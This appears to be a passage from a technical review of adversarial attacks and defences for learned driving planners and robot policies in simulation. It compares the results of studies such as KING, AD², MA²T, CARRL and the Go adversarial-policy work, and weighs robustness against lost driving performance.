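The original planner crashed in every held-out scene because the researchers had kept only scenes in which it crashed. The attacking vehicles follow fixed paths in these tests, so a planner that drives slightly faster or slower may avoid them by luck. This probably explains why more training on ordinary traffic alone cut the collision rate to 57 per cent. The further drop from 57 to 29 per cent is a fairer measure of how much training on the attacks helped than the full drop from 100 per cent.

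The result at the junctions is stronger evidence, since KING had not generated those scenarios. Trained on both kinds of data, the planner crashed on about 7 of the 82 routes instead of 14, while the expert crashed on 3. The driving score rose by only 3.5 points, which shows that collisions have little effect on it. Hanselmann and colleagues trained the planner purely by imitation, without a safety constraint, and did not run KING again on the retrained planner to look for new collisions.

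### Attacks on camera-based planners

An attacker can also interfere with the camera images. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested three such attacks on two end-to-end planners, TransFuser and InterFuser, which combine cameras with a laser scanner. The first imitates the blur that occurs when sound waves disturb a camera's image stabiliser. The second adds faint patterns that make object detectors report vehicles that aren't there, changing each pixel value by at most 4 or 8. The third imitates the coloured stripes that electromagnetic interference puts across an image. The attacker had no access to the planners and did not interfere with the laser scanner.

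Each cell shows the driving score of TransFuser, then that of InterFuser. Without an attack, they scored 100 and 74.2.

| Attack | Every image | Every 4th image | Every 11th image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 / 1.5 | 18 / 26.1 | 36 / 70 |
| False objects, budget 4 | 23.4 / 70 | 1.1 / 70 | 60 / 42 |
| False objects, budget 8 | 5.4 / 50 | 21.6 / 35 | 60 / 42 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 / 60 | 100 / 12.6 | 21.6 / 100 |

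Blurring every image severely lowered both planners' scores, and blurring fewer than two images per second still lowered TransFuser's by 64 points. The other results are erratic. They come from a single route of 1,130 metres, where one collision with a vehicle takes 40 points off a perfect score. InterFuser scored higher under some attacks than without one, because on the normal drive it stopped so often that it ran out of time.

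Two of TransFuser's lowest scores also came from opposite failures. Under constant blur, it covered 65 per cent of the route with a penalty equivalent to about twelve vehicle collisions, while under constant strong interference it committed no infractions but covered about three metres.

Neither planner had adversarial training or a cost limit. InterFuser has a safety controller that restricts the planner's commands at run time, and Sahu and colleagues attribute the smaller losses under attack to it. They propose a detector that compares overlapping camera views and successive images. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but they had trained it on the same three attacks and didn't test whether a car relying on it would drive safely.

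Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three planners from Leaderboard 1.0 (NEAT, TCP and Rails) by placing printed patches on surfaces in the simulated town. Their attacker has the weights of the planner's vision network but not the rest of its software, and does not need to make the patch inconspicuous. Patches that made a car stop often worked on different planners. Making a car steer out of its lane was harder, because the planner's other software could overrule the network. In NEAT and TCP, for example, if the network's path points too far from the next GPS point on the route, the car steers towards that point instead.

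Such rules can also hide a planner's weaknesses in a test. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller often replaces a planner's steering with the direction of the next route point, in some situations in more than half of all time steps. When they removed this rule in a test on ten routes, the driving score of UniAD, an end-to-end planner, fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while that of VAD, a similar planner, stayed at about 52. A car that used no sensor data and drove towards the route points at a constant 5 metres per second scored 48.6.

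### Adversarial training of separate modules

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests a defence called MA²T on the same two planners, UniAD and VAD. UniAD has five modules, which track vehicles, map the road, forecast movements, estimate which areas will be occupied, and plan the path. Ordinary adversarial training would alter only the camera images, but MA²T also adds false signals to the data that the modules pass to one another.

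At each training step, the program uses five gradient steps to search for the changes to the images and four internal signals that most increase the combined error of all modules. It limits these changes to 0.8 for the images and 0.1 for each signal. It then trains the network to reduce the error despite the changes, giving more weight to modules whose error falls more slowly than the others'. The weighting made little difference, since the three weights that the paper reports ended between 0.98 and 1.02, and training without weighting raised the planning error by only 0.08 metres.

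Most of the tests were open-loop, using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset and an attack budget of 0.2. Under AutoAttack, the strongest standard attack, MA²T cut UniAD's average planning error from 2.55 metres to 1.78, while the best conventional adversarial training method cut it to 2.15. Against the one-step fast gradient sign method, all the conventional methods did better than MA²T. VAD's results are odd because its error after MA²T was higher without an attack (1.08 metres) than under one of the stronger attacks (0.89 metres).

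Zhang and colleagues also ran both planners in CARLA on Leaderboard 2.0 and some shorter routes. The attacker computed one noise pattern in advance and added it to every image. This attack is a much weaker test than one that adapts to each image or to the retrained planner. The table shows the driving score, then the success rate in situations that call for emergency braking.

| Planner | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | MA²T, attacked |
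|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.4 / 14.5% | 37.9 / 7.3% | 38.9 / 27.4% |
| VAD | 37.7 / 14.5% | 25.6 / 0% | 35.4 / 11.8% |

UniAD's driving score hardly changed under attack, so the defence had little to restore. Zhang and colleagues connected the planners to CARLA through Bench2Drive's software. If they used the software's default controller, its steering rule may have hidden much of the damage to UniAD.

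The paper gives two figures for VAD's result with the defence, 35.39 in the results table and 26.87 in the text. The first would be a substantial recovery, but the second would mean that the defence regained only about 1 of the 12 lost points. UniAD's braking result is also doubtful, because it is identical to its result for traffic signs, 27.41 per cent, and almost twice what the planner achieved without an attack. The CARLA test does not compare MA²T with any other defence or run the retrained planners without an attack. MA²T has no safety constraint, as it reduces the modules' errors without separately limiting collisions.

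### Current scores on Bench2Drive

The planners in these attack studies are no longer the best. Leaderboard 2.0 never became a good place to compare newer ones. According to *ETA* (2025), its long routes attracted few entries, all with extremely low scores, and by December 2024 its test server had temporarily closed. Most developers now report Bench2Drive scores. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight planners on all 220 routes in 2026, with these results for six of them:

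| Planner | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (hand-written rules) | 96.6 | 91.2% |
| TFv6 | 94.5 | 85.9% |
| SimLingo | 87.7 | 71.2% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 81.8 | 57.3% |
| VAD | 46.2 | 17.9% |
| UniAD | 37.6 | 11.0% |

PDM-Lite and CaRL receive information from the simulator that a real car would not have. The figures for UniAD and VAD come from a corrected version of the test, without the steering rule. In early 2025, *Bridging Past and Future* still listed UniAD at 45.8, VAD at 42.4, and its own method at 50.1. TFv6, which is based on TransFuser, scores nearly as well as the rule-based driver but still fails on one short route in seven.

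None of these scores involves an attacker. Bench2Drive is also an easy test of generalisation, because its routes are only about 150 metres long and developers train their planners in the same towns. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests generalisation with 100 pairs of routes that share a location and traffic, but one route in each pair contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned planners fell by an average of 22.8 per cent on the changed routes. SimLingo's fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent. A rule-based driver with full information still completed 95.3 per cent of the changed routes, so the new situations were solvable.

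The worst case was a wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four best learned planners went from nearly perfect results to zero. One of them, TransFuser++, drove into the wall even though its laser scanner could detect it. These scenes were designed by hand and not optimised against any planner, so a deliberate attacker could probably cause worse failures.

Recent studies of attacks on newer end-to-end planners often use test systems other than CARLA. *Off the Rails* (2026) used NAVSIM, which scores a single four-second plan against recorded traffic. Printed patches lowered the score of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3 per cent, but direct changes to its input images lowered it substantially. Like an open-loop test, NAVSIM can't show whether errors would build up over a longer drive.

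### Cost limits in CARLA

None of the CARLA studies above trains a planner under attack while limiting the planner's average cost. The closest experiments are the left-turn tests in SUMO, where IGCARL and CARRL combine an attacker with constraints on the planner.

CARLA would suit such an experiment, since its benchmarks already record every collision and red-light violation. A designer could use collisions per route as the cost and route completion as the reward.

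### Traffic, rendering and real vehicles

The other drivers in CARLA are simpler than real ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) reports that the simulator's built-in autopilot drives the 100 to 200 background vehicles in Leaderboard 1.0. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on highway planners, note that CARLA's standard scenarios vary the location but keep the behaviour of other road users fixed. A planner can therefore learn when a particular car will pull out, and fail when a driver does so a second earlier. KING's success in causing collisions suggests that planners do fail this way.

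*DriveE2E* (2025) replays 800 recorded traffic scenes in CARLA models of 15 real junctions. The vehicles move as the real drivers did but, as in CAT's replayed scenes, they don't react to the planner's car.

CARLA's images also look different from real ones, which affects attacks as well as planners. Wong and colleagues had to adjust the colours of their patches because the simulator's daylight bleached them. A robustness score from CARLA could be too low for a real car, because a patch that works in the simulator may fail in front of a real camera. It could also be too high, because an attacker who designs a patch for real light may succeed where the simulated patch failed.

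Gerstenecker and colleagues don't expect their results to carry over directly to real roads, and Xu and colleagues think such a planner needs track tests before anyone deploys it. Sahu and colleagues and the MA²T team leave tests on real vehicles to future work.

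## Why might robustness not carry over to attacks absent from training?

Adversarial training teaches a planner to withstand the attacks it met in training. An attack that uses a different method, has a larger budget, comes at a different time or targets a different part of the system can still make the planner fail. Similar failures have occurred in simulated robots, simulated cars and programs that play Go. Protection sometimes carries over to new attacks, mostly when training included varied attackers or attackers that kept learning, but it is usually only partial.

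### A braking example

A car drives at 15 m/s towards a stopped lorry and can brake at 7.6 m/s², the limits used in the left-turn tests. Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{15^2}{2\times 7.6}=14.8\ \text{m}.$$

Suppose the planner trained only with errors of up to 2 metres in the measured gap. It has learned to brake fully once the measured gap falls to 2 metres more than the stopping distance for the measured speed.

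| Error | True gap when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 m | Stops 2 m short |
| Gap reads 2 m too long | 14.8 m | Just stops in time |
| Speed reads 1 m/s too low | 14.9 m | Stops 0.1 m short |
| Speed reads 1.5 m/s too low | 14.0 m | Hits the lorry at about 3.5 m/s |
| Gap 2 m too long and speed 1 m/s too low | 12.9 m | Hits the lorry at about 5.4 m/s |

The 2-metre margin also covers small speed errors, although training included none. If the speedometer reads 14 m/s, the planner calculates that it needs 12.9 metres to stop, adds the margin and brakes just early enough. If it reads 13.5 m/s, the planner brakes at 14.0 metres, which is too late. A tester who tried only an error of 1 m/s would wrongly conclude that the planner could cope with a faulty speedometer.

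The last row combines two errors that cause no collision on their own. Other faults use up the same 2-metre margin. The car covers that distance in 0.13 seconds, so a longer delay in the sensor data causes a collision, and so does a wet road that reduces braking below 6.7 m/s². A neural network doesn't store its margin as a number an engineer could look up, so it is hard to tell which errors the margin covers.

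### Training attackers that miss the worst case

An attacker can find a weakness that the training attacker missed, even with the same budget and inputs. Liu and colleagues trained one version of ADV-PPOL, their constrained policy, against the maximum-cost attack and another against the maximum-reward attack, then tested each version under both. The table shows the average costs, where the cost limit is 5.

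| Task | Trained on maximum cost: same attack | Trained on maximum cost: other attack | Trained on maximum reward: same attack | Trained on maximum reward: other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 3.0 | 13.5 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Ant-Run | 2.2 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Car-Circle | 1.4 | 9.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.9 | 11.2 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 1.9 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

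The policies trained on the maximum-cost attack met the limit under that attack in all six tasks but broke it under the maximum-reward attack in five. In Drone-Circle, the average cost rose from 0.88 to 11.16. The standard deviation around the higher average is 22, so some episodes must have been far more dangerous than the average. The policies trained on the maximum-reward attack held up better under the attack they hadn't trained on, breaking the limit under the maximum-cost attack in only two tasks.

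The difference may arise because successful training weakens the signal that the maximum-cost attacker relies on. This attacker searches for observations that raise the estimated future cost. Once the policy is safe almost everywhere, that estimate is close to zero for most actions, so it barely distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. Reward still differs between actions, so the maximum-reward attacker can keep finding harmful changes. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

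Attackers that learn by trial and error can also miss the worst case. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained attackers to steer Safety Gym's Point and Car robots to a false goal by adding to their motor commands. Some attackers received both the robot's observations and its commands, and others received only the commands. With Point, the better-informed attackers reached the false goal about 6 times per episode, while those that received only commands reached it about 11 times. A perfect attacker would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore the extra information. Lee and colleagues suggest that the observations acted as noise that made learning harder. A robot trained against the better-informed attackers would therefore have faced the weaker attack.

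### Weak attacks in testing

A weak test attack makes a defence look better than it is. Liu and colleagues tested an adaptive version of the maximum-action-difference attack that acts only when the cost critic rates the situation as risky. In the three Run tasks, undefended policies had costs of only 1.8 to 3.7 under this attack, within the limit of 5, compared with 66 to 184 under the maximum-cost attack.

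In Drone-Circle, this adaptive attack raised the undefended policy's cost to 29. Zhang's smoothness penalty, which trains a policy to react little to small changes in its input, reduced the cost to 1.9. Under the maximum-cost attack, however, the smoothed policy had a cost of 72.8, three times that of the undefended policy under the same attack. A tester who used only the adaptive attack could have missed this failure.

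Training with the penalty used the plain version of the same attack, so the policy had in effect been trained for the easier test. It learned to keep its largest change of action small, but the maximum-cost attack searches for harmful changes of action, which need not be large. Under that attack, the smoothed policy earned a reward of 339, compared with 153 for the undefended one, so part of the rise in cost may also come from the drone staying in the air longer, which leaves more time for unsafe steps.

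The same pattern appeared with the Ant robot. In Ant-Run, the smoothed policy had a cost of 1.0 under the adaptive attack, 71 under the maximum-cost attack and 123 under the maximum-reward attack. In Car-Run, the policy trained with random noise looked just as good under the adaptive attack, with a cost of 0.3, but its cost rose to 184 under the maximum-cost attack.

### Larger budgets

Robustness can drop sharply as the attack budget grows. CARRL, the planner that Wei and colleagues trained against a few well-timed attacks, completed 96.3 per cent of its left turns at a budget of 0.03 and 95.6 per cent at 0.05. At 0.07, it completed only 61.3 per cent and crashed in the rest. SAC-Lagrangian, which has a safety constraint but was not trained under attack, declined more evenly, completing 68, 48 and 39 per cent at the same budgets.

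A safety margin would produce such a sudden drop. In the braking example, the car stops in time at any speed error up to 1.05 m/s and crashes at any larger error. If speeds are divided by 20 m/s, as in the highway-env example, a budget of 0.05 corresponds to an error of 1.0 m/s, just below that threshold, and a budget of 0.07 to 1.4 m/s, above it. The left-turn simulator may scale its inputs differently, so the match with CARRL's results could be a coincidence.

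Wei and colleagues don't say which budget they used in training. If they trained one planner at 0.05 and then attacked it at 0.07, the drop clearly shows that its robustness didn't carry over. If they trained a separate planner for each budget, 0.07 may be too much for any planner of this kind, because errors that large may make an unsafe gap look the same as a safe one.

### Small changes that add up

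A planner's actions can be relatively stable when one observation changes slightly, and the planner can still perform badly under attack. Fan and colleagues measured this stability in IGCARL, their own planner, and in the planners they compared it with. They took five observations from a left turn and changed each one in the direction that most affected the planner's acceleration, and in another direction at right angles to it. Apart from IGCARL, the most stable planner was TD3, a standard algorithm without any defence, but it completed only 5.3 per cent of its turns when IGCARL's attacker had a budget of 0.05.

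The check covered smaller changes than the attack. It limited the total length of the change to 0.1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker could alter all 26 inputs by 0.05 each, which gives a length of

$$0.05\times\sqrt{26}=0.255 .$$

A planner can be stable within the smaller distance and still react strongly within the larger one. The sample of only five observations may also have missed the situations in which TD3 was sensitive. TD3 is also a weak example because, even without an attack, it completed only 74 per cent of its turns.

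Even a planner that reacts only slightly to each false observation can crash if the resulting errors are all in the same direction. An attack that adds a tenth of full acceleration (0.76 m/s²) puts the car 2 metres further along the road after 2.3 seconds. That is the whole margin in the braking example, although no single action looks wrong. Fan and colleagues concluded from TD3's failure that local smoothness doesn't guarantee overall robustness.

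### Attacks with different timing

During training, CARRL faced attacks on at most five steps per turn. Wei and colleagues also tested it against an attacker that could act at every step, and compared it with HFRRL, a planner they had trained under such continuous attacks. In this test, CARRL's collision rate was 26.8 per cent lower than HFRRL's, but its success rate was also 6.5 per cent lower.

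Both rates can fall together because a car that waits too long fails without crashing. If the two figures are percentage points, like the other gains in the paper, CARRL ran out of time more often than HFRRL, by about a third of all turns. CARRL still protected against collisions under continuous attacks, but its ability to finish the turn carried over less well. Stopping at a junction is safer than crashing but may still be hazardous.

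HFRRL's training under continuous attacks didn't carry over to attacks at only a few steps. In theory it should have, because an attacker that can act at every step can also choose to act at only five, so a planner that withstands every continuous attack also withstands every sparse one. But HFRRL and DARRL, which was also trained under continuous attacks, did worse than CARRL under the sparse attack, and even without any attack. Wei and colleagues attribute this to too few accurate observations in training, which left these planners with little experience of normal driving.

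An attacker can also choose how its false observations change from one step to the next. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies temporally coupled attacks, which limit that change as well as keeping to the usual budget. The limit is fixed, in most tests at a fifth of the budget, unlike the one in the time-linked attack used to test TCRL. With a budget of 0.05, an error in one input could then move by only 0.01 per step, so it would need ten steps to swing from one extreme to the other, while an ordinary attacker could make the swing in one. A limit of at least twice the budget would have no effect.

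Errors that persist in one direction can be harder to withstand than errors that alternate. If a car's gap reading is too long at one step and too short at the next, the planner speeds up and then slows down, which partly cancels the effect. If the reading stays too long, every action brings the car closer to the vehicle ahead. Simulated robots trained with WocaR, the group's earlier method, stayed upright under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under temporally coupled attacks.

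Every coupled attack is also an ordinary attack with the same budget, so a policy that withstood all ordinary attacks would also withstand the coupled ones. WocaR failed against coupled attacks, so its training and the ordinary attacks used to test it must have missed some of the worst cases. Liang and colleagues argue that the extra limit on coupled attacks helps the attacker by leaving fewer options to search, provided those options include strong attacks.

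ADV-PPOL had a similar weakness in tests by Xu and colleagues. In Ball-Run, for example, its cost rose from 4.6 under the maximum-cost attack to 29 under the time-linked one, though its cost barely changed in the two Car tasks. The time-linked attack also tries to lower the reward, and this different aim may explain the increase as much as the timing does.

### Attacks on commands and natural changes

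Training against false observations may give no protection against an attacker who changes the planner's commands on their way to the motors. Lee and colleagues compared how well 20 Car policies, which differed only in their random seeds, resisted such an attack. The policies that most often used full power in either direction resisted it best, while those that often chose intermediate commands were the most vulnerable.

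Switching between full acceleration and full braking, which helps a policy withstand attacks on its commands, is roughly the opposite of what helps against false observations. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies that responded smoothly to their observations better withstood observation attacks. A policy that switches between extremes can't be smooth near the point where it switches. Training a planner to be smooth might therefore make it easier to attack through its commands, although nobody in these studies trained a policy against one attack and tested it on the other. Constant switching would also wear out a vehicle's parts.

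Lee and colleagues then tried three kinds of adversarial training. Training the robot from scratch failed, whether the attacker was learning at the same time or already trained. Only fine-tuning a trained robot against a trained attacker worked. After fine-tuning, the attacker reached its false goal about 6 times per episode, down from about 11, and the robot reached its own goal 6 times, up from 1. Success depended heavily on the random seed. The team suspects that a full-strength attacker sometimes left the robot with no good attempts to learn from.

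Some harmful changes need no attacker who knows the policy. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared computed attacks with natural changes to the environment that don't depend on the policy. The natural changes harmed policies with image-like inputs about as much as the best computed attacks did, and the altered images were closer to the originals on a measure of perceptual similarity. For a planner with cameras, natural changes could include a different exposure or a slightly tilted lens.

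A perturbation budget can easily exclude the changes caused by a tilted camera. The tilt gives many pixels the values of their neighbours, so at the edge between a dark car and a bright sky, a pixel may change by most of its range. That is far more than a budget of 0.05 allows, yet the picture still looks normal to a person. Training within the budget therefore never includes such images, even though they are more likely on a real road than computed attacks.

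In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), Korkmaz found that adversarially trained policies are sensitive to some of the same changes as ordinary policies. An attacker with no access to the defended policy can therefore look for harmful changes on an ordinary policy and then try them on the defended one. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) summarises this line of research as showing that such black-box attacks work on adversarially trained policies, and that these policies also cope much less well with new conditions than ordinary ones do.

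### Defended Go programs

The longest series of attacks and defences comes from Go, in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe until the attacker captures it. One of the researchers, an experienced player, learned to use this attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

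KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the defended program never lost to the original attacker. But when they trained that attacker further against the defended program, the attacker's win rate rose to 92 per cent. The extra training took 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence and changed the attacker's strategy only slightly.

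They also found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games. In February 2024, the developer added examples of it and of a newer ring attack to the training. KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 possible continuations before each move, but another ring attack then won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo examined 65,536.

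Tseng and colleagues next tried a defence in which the attacker keeps learning, which is closer to how IGCARL and CARRL are trained. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its win rate stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved program. The final program beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still found a winning variation, using about a quarter of the program's total computing.

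The most informative test used another attacker, which had never played the versions from the intermediate rounds. With less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing, it won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 continuations per move. The attacker used yet another kind of ring. The differences between the rings hardly matter to a human player, but the program had learned to handle only particular kinds. Replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, didn't remove the weakness either.

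The nine rounds did make the final program harder to beat than the undefended one when it searched deeply. When the program's search increased fourfold, the new attacker needed slightly more than four times the computing to keep up.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected robustness to be easier there. The attacker can only make legal moves, the program is already far better than any human, and playing well against a hostile opponent doesn't conflict with playing well in general. A planner in traffic has none of these advantages. However, someone attacking a Go program can query its network freely and play a very large number of games against it. Attacking a car this way would require a copy of its planner and a good simulator.

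### Training that did carry over

Robustness usually carries over at least partly. In Liu's experiments, five policies trained on the maximum-cost attack exceeded the cost limit under the maximum-reward attack, but their costs were still well below those of undefended policies. The reduction was at least 83 per cent in every task except Drone-Circle, where it was 44 per cent. In Ant-Circle, the cost fell from 81 to 9. The best result was in Car-Run, where training on either attack kept the cost at 0.04 or less under the maximum-cost, maximum-reward and adaptive attacks, compared with 184, 184 and 3.7 respectively for an undefended policy.

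Xu and colleagues designed TCRL to resist time-linked attacks. In all four of their tasks, it had zero cost under random noise and under the maximum-action-difference attack. These are easier tests, and an undefended policy also had costs below 0.4 under the maximum-action-difference attack in the two Car tasks, though its cost in Ball-Run was 49.

IGCARL also stayed stable under changes that its own attacker hadn't chosen. In the check with five observations, its action never shifted by more than 0.1. With random noise of length 0.05, the shift stayed within 0.15, while DARRL's sometimes exceeded 0.2. Oddly, random noise moved IGCARL's action further than changes up to twice as large in the most harmful direction, probably because the five observations were not the ones to which IGCARL was most sensitive. Both checks measured changes in acceleration, not crashes, and TD3's results show that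 such stability can be weak evidence of safety.

CARRL's protection carried over to heavier traffic. When more vehicles arrived than in the default setting, it still completed almost all its turns at a budget of 0.03 and more than half at 0.07. But the attacker was the same kind as in training, so this result doesn't show whether the protection carries over to new attacks.

Liang and colleagues designed GRAD to keep a policy from specialising in one attacker. GRAD maintains a growing collection of policies and another of attackers. It plays them against each other and calculates how often each side should use each member of its collection to be as hard to exploit as possible. It then trains a new policy against attackers drawn in those proportions, trains a new attacker against policies drawn in the same way, and adds both to the collections. Old attackers stay in the collection, so a new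 policy must still be able to handle them.

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on five simulated robots, with new attackers trained from scratch against each finished policy. GRAD was more robust than earlier methods under ordinary and temporally coupled attacks, and also when the attacker changed the robot's actions or its physics. But the training attacker targets either observations or actions, depending on the test, so these results provide little evidence on whether training against attacks on one protects against attacks on the other. They also proved that GRAD approaches a solution that neither side can improve on, but only for tasks of limited length with a fixed number of possible actions. The proof therefore doesn't cover a robot or car that can choose any acceleration within a range.

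Protection against dangerous drivers also partly carried over. Training on KING's scenarios halved crashes in hand-written junction scenarios that KING hadn't generated. In the tests by Stoler and colleagues, training on CAT's attacks also reduced crashes under GOOSE's and SEAL's attacks, but not in unaltered recordings of risky traffic.

Training with SEAL carried over better and raised the success rate on the risky recordings by 10 percentage points. In one recording where a car has to merge into the right-hand lane, the planner trained with CAT began to merge, hesitated and was hit from behind, while the one trained with SEAL waited for a large enough gap and merged safely. But the planner trained with SEAL succeeded in only 38 per cent of the risky scenes, whereas replaying the human driver's original path succeeded in 97 per cent.

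## What does robustness cost in ordinary driving?

A planner trained to withstand attacks usually drives more slowly or gets less done when nobody is attacking it. In six simulated robot tasks, such training lowered the reward in normal conditions by 10 to 56 per cent. In a simulated left turn, a robust car completed every trip but drove 15 per cent more slowly than an undefended one. The drop in performance depends heavily on the training method, and some of it is avoidable.

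### Wider margins and slower reactions

Suppose a car needs 3 seconds to turn left across a lane where traffic drives at 15 m/s. With accurate readings, it can go if the oncoming car is at least 45 metres away. With a budget of 0.05 and the highway-env scaling, an attacker could make the gap look 5 metres longer and the oncoming car 1 m/s slower than they are. A car measured at 15 m/s might then be travelling at 16 m/s and cover 48 metres during the turn, so a robust planner has to wait for a measured gap of at least 53 metres to allow for the 5-metre error.

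On an ordinary trip the readings are correct, but the robust planner still rejects every gap between 45 and 53 metres. If cars pass at random, one every 2 seconds on average, 22 per cent of gaps are long enough for the undefended planner and 17 per cent for the robust one. The robust car waits for 5.9 gaps on average instead of 4.5.

Robustness also limits how sharply a planner can react to small real changes. In the bounds that Liu and colleagues derived, L measures how fast the policy's action probabilities change with its input. A policy that always waits when the gap is 40 metres and always goes when it is 45 needs an L of at least 20, because 5 metres is only 0.05 on the normalised scale. An attacker who can change the input by 0.05 can then reverse the decision. With an L of 4, neither that attacker nor a real change of 5 metres can shift more than 20 per cent of the probability. If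 the policy never goes at 40 metres, it goes at most 20 per cent of the time at 45, and it can't be certain to go until the gap reaches 65. An L of zero gives complete protection, but the policy then behaves the same way whatever it observes.

The same problem arises when the car ahead starts to brake. At 5 m/s², that car slows by 1 m/s in 0.2 seconds, and an attacker could fake a change of that size. A planner that ignores such changes travels another 3 metres before it responds. Braking at every one makes a collision with the car ahead less likely, but the planner will then also brake for sensor noise.

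### Reward without an attack

This table shows the average reward without an attack in the experiments by Liu's group. ADV-PPOL is the version trained on the maximum-cost attack.

| Task | No defence | Smoothness penalty | ADV-PPOL | Loss with ADV-PPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 534 | 506 | 10% |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 339 | 263 | 24% |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 700 | 615 | 12% |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 436 | 270 | 40% |
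| Drone-Circle | 707 | 600 | 310 | 56% |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 198 | 122 | 35% |

Reward probably drops more in the Circle tasks because of their formula, which divides the robot's speed around the circle by 1 plus its distance from the circle. A robot one unit away gets half the reward of one on the circle at the same speed. The safe region is narrower than the circle, so a robot that keeps well inside the region loses a lot of reward. In Car-Run, driving slightly slower takes only slightly more time.

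This caution added little safety in normal conditions, since the undefended policies already met the cost limit of 5. The cost fell most in Drone-Circle, from 4.6 to zero, and Ant-Circle, from 4.5 to 1.2. The smoothness penalty reduced reward much less, keeping at least 95 per cent of it in five tasks, but it left the policies unsafe under attack.

A policy can be made robust without losing as much reward as ADV-PPOL did. In Car-Circle, the constrained algorithm FOCOPS had a reward of 304 without a defence and 306 after training on the maximum-reward attack, and the trained policy's cost stayed below 2 under both critic-based attacks. Its reward was higher than ADV-PPOL's 270, so part of ADV-PPOL's loss came from the algorithm or its settings. However, even the undefended FOCOPS policy was cautious, with about a third less reward than the undefended PPO policy.

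### Speed in the left turn

In the left-turn test by Wei and colleagues, CARRL, PPO and FNI completed every turn when they were not attacked. CARRL averaged 10.98 m/s, PPO 12.97 and FNI 12.62, so CARRL would take about 18 per cent longer than PPO to cover the same distance. CARRL averaged 10.91 m/s under attack at a budget of 0.05, so it drives slowly whether or not it is under attack.

Wei and colleagues consider the lower speed justified in a safety-critical situation, but their reward function may also have encouraged slow driving. The reward at each step is the car's speed divided by 15, so over a fixed distance a slow car receives almost the same total as a fast one. Taking 12 steps instead of 10 lowers the total by only about 1 per cent, because later rewards are discounted. A reward that penalised the time taken might have produced a faster robust planner.

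DARRL had a different drawback. Without an attack, it averaged 12.73 m/s but crashed in 18 per cent of turns. Robust training may not be the only cause of these crashes, since SAC and TD3, which had no such training, crashed in 11 and 13 per cent of turns.

### The case against robust training in 2021

An early objection to adversarial training came from tests on a real robot. For *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a four-wheeled carrier that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network detects hand gestures that switch the robot on or off. Another takes 541 distance readings from a laser scanner and selects one of seven movements, such as forward, backward or stay.

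They trained the gesture network with attacks that changed each colour value by up to 1 or 2 steps on a scale of 256. For the scanner network, they used a safety rule that forbids driving forward when an object is very close ahead. At level 1, the rule applies when three neighbouring laser beams measure less than 20 centimetres. At level 2, one beam is enough, and level 3 also covers a wider range of readings from the other beams. An interval calculation like RADIAL's guaranteed that the network obeyed the rule for all these readings.

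Each version then faced seven practical scenarios without an attacker. The gesture results count misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot on or off.

| Network | Training | Validation accuracy | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Normal | 98.4% | 2 misread |
| Gestures | Attacks of 1 step | 92.8% | 2 misread |
| Gestures | Attacks of 2 steps | 71.9% | 18 misread |
| Scanner | Normal | 84.7% | 7 of 7 scenarios passed |
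| Scanner | Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Scanner | Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Scanner | Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The normally trained scanner network passed every scenario, but an attack could make it drive forward when a large object was 10 centimetres ahead. The other versions were immune to this attack but worse at following a person.

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. A transient error is an isolated mistake among similar inputs that the network handles correctly. A systematic error affects all inputs, and a conditional error affects only one kind of situation. They classed the misread gestures as transient because these occurred in all seven scenarios. The scanner network's errors were conditional because, at levels 1 and 2, it failed only while driving forward. It failed at driving around boxes, along a narrow hallway and, at level 2,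 through a gate. These all involve passing close to objects, so the network had probably extended the ban on driving forward to situations where driving forward was safe.

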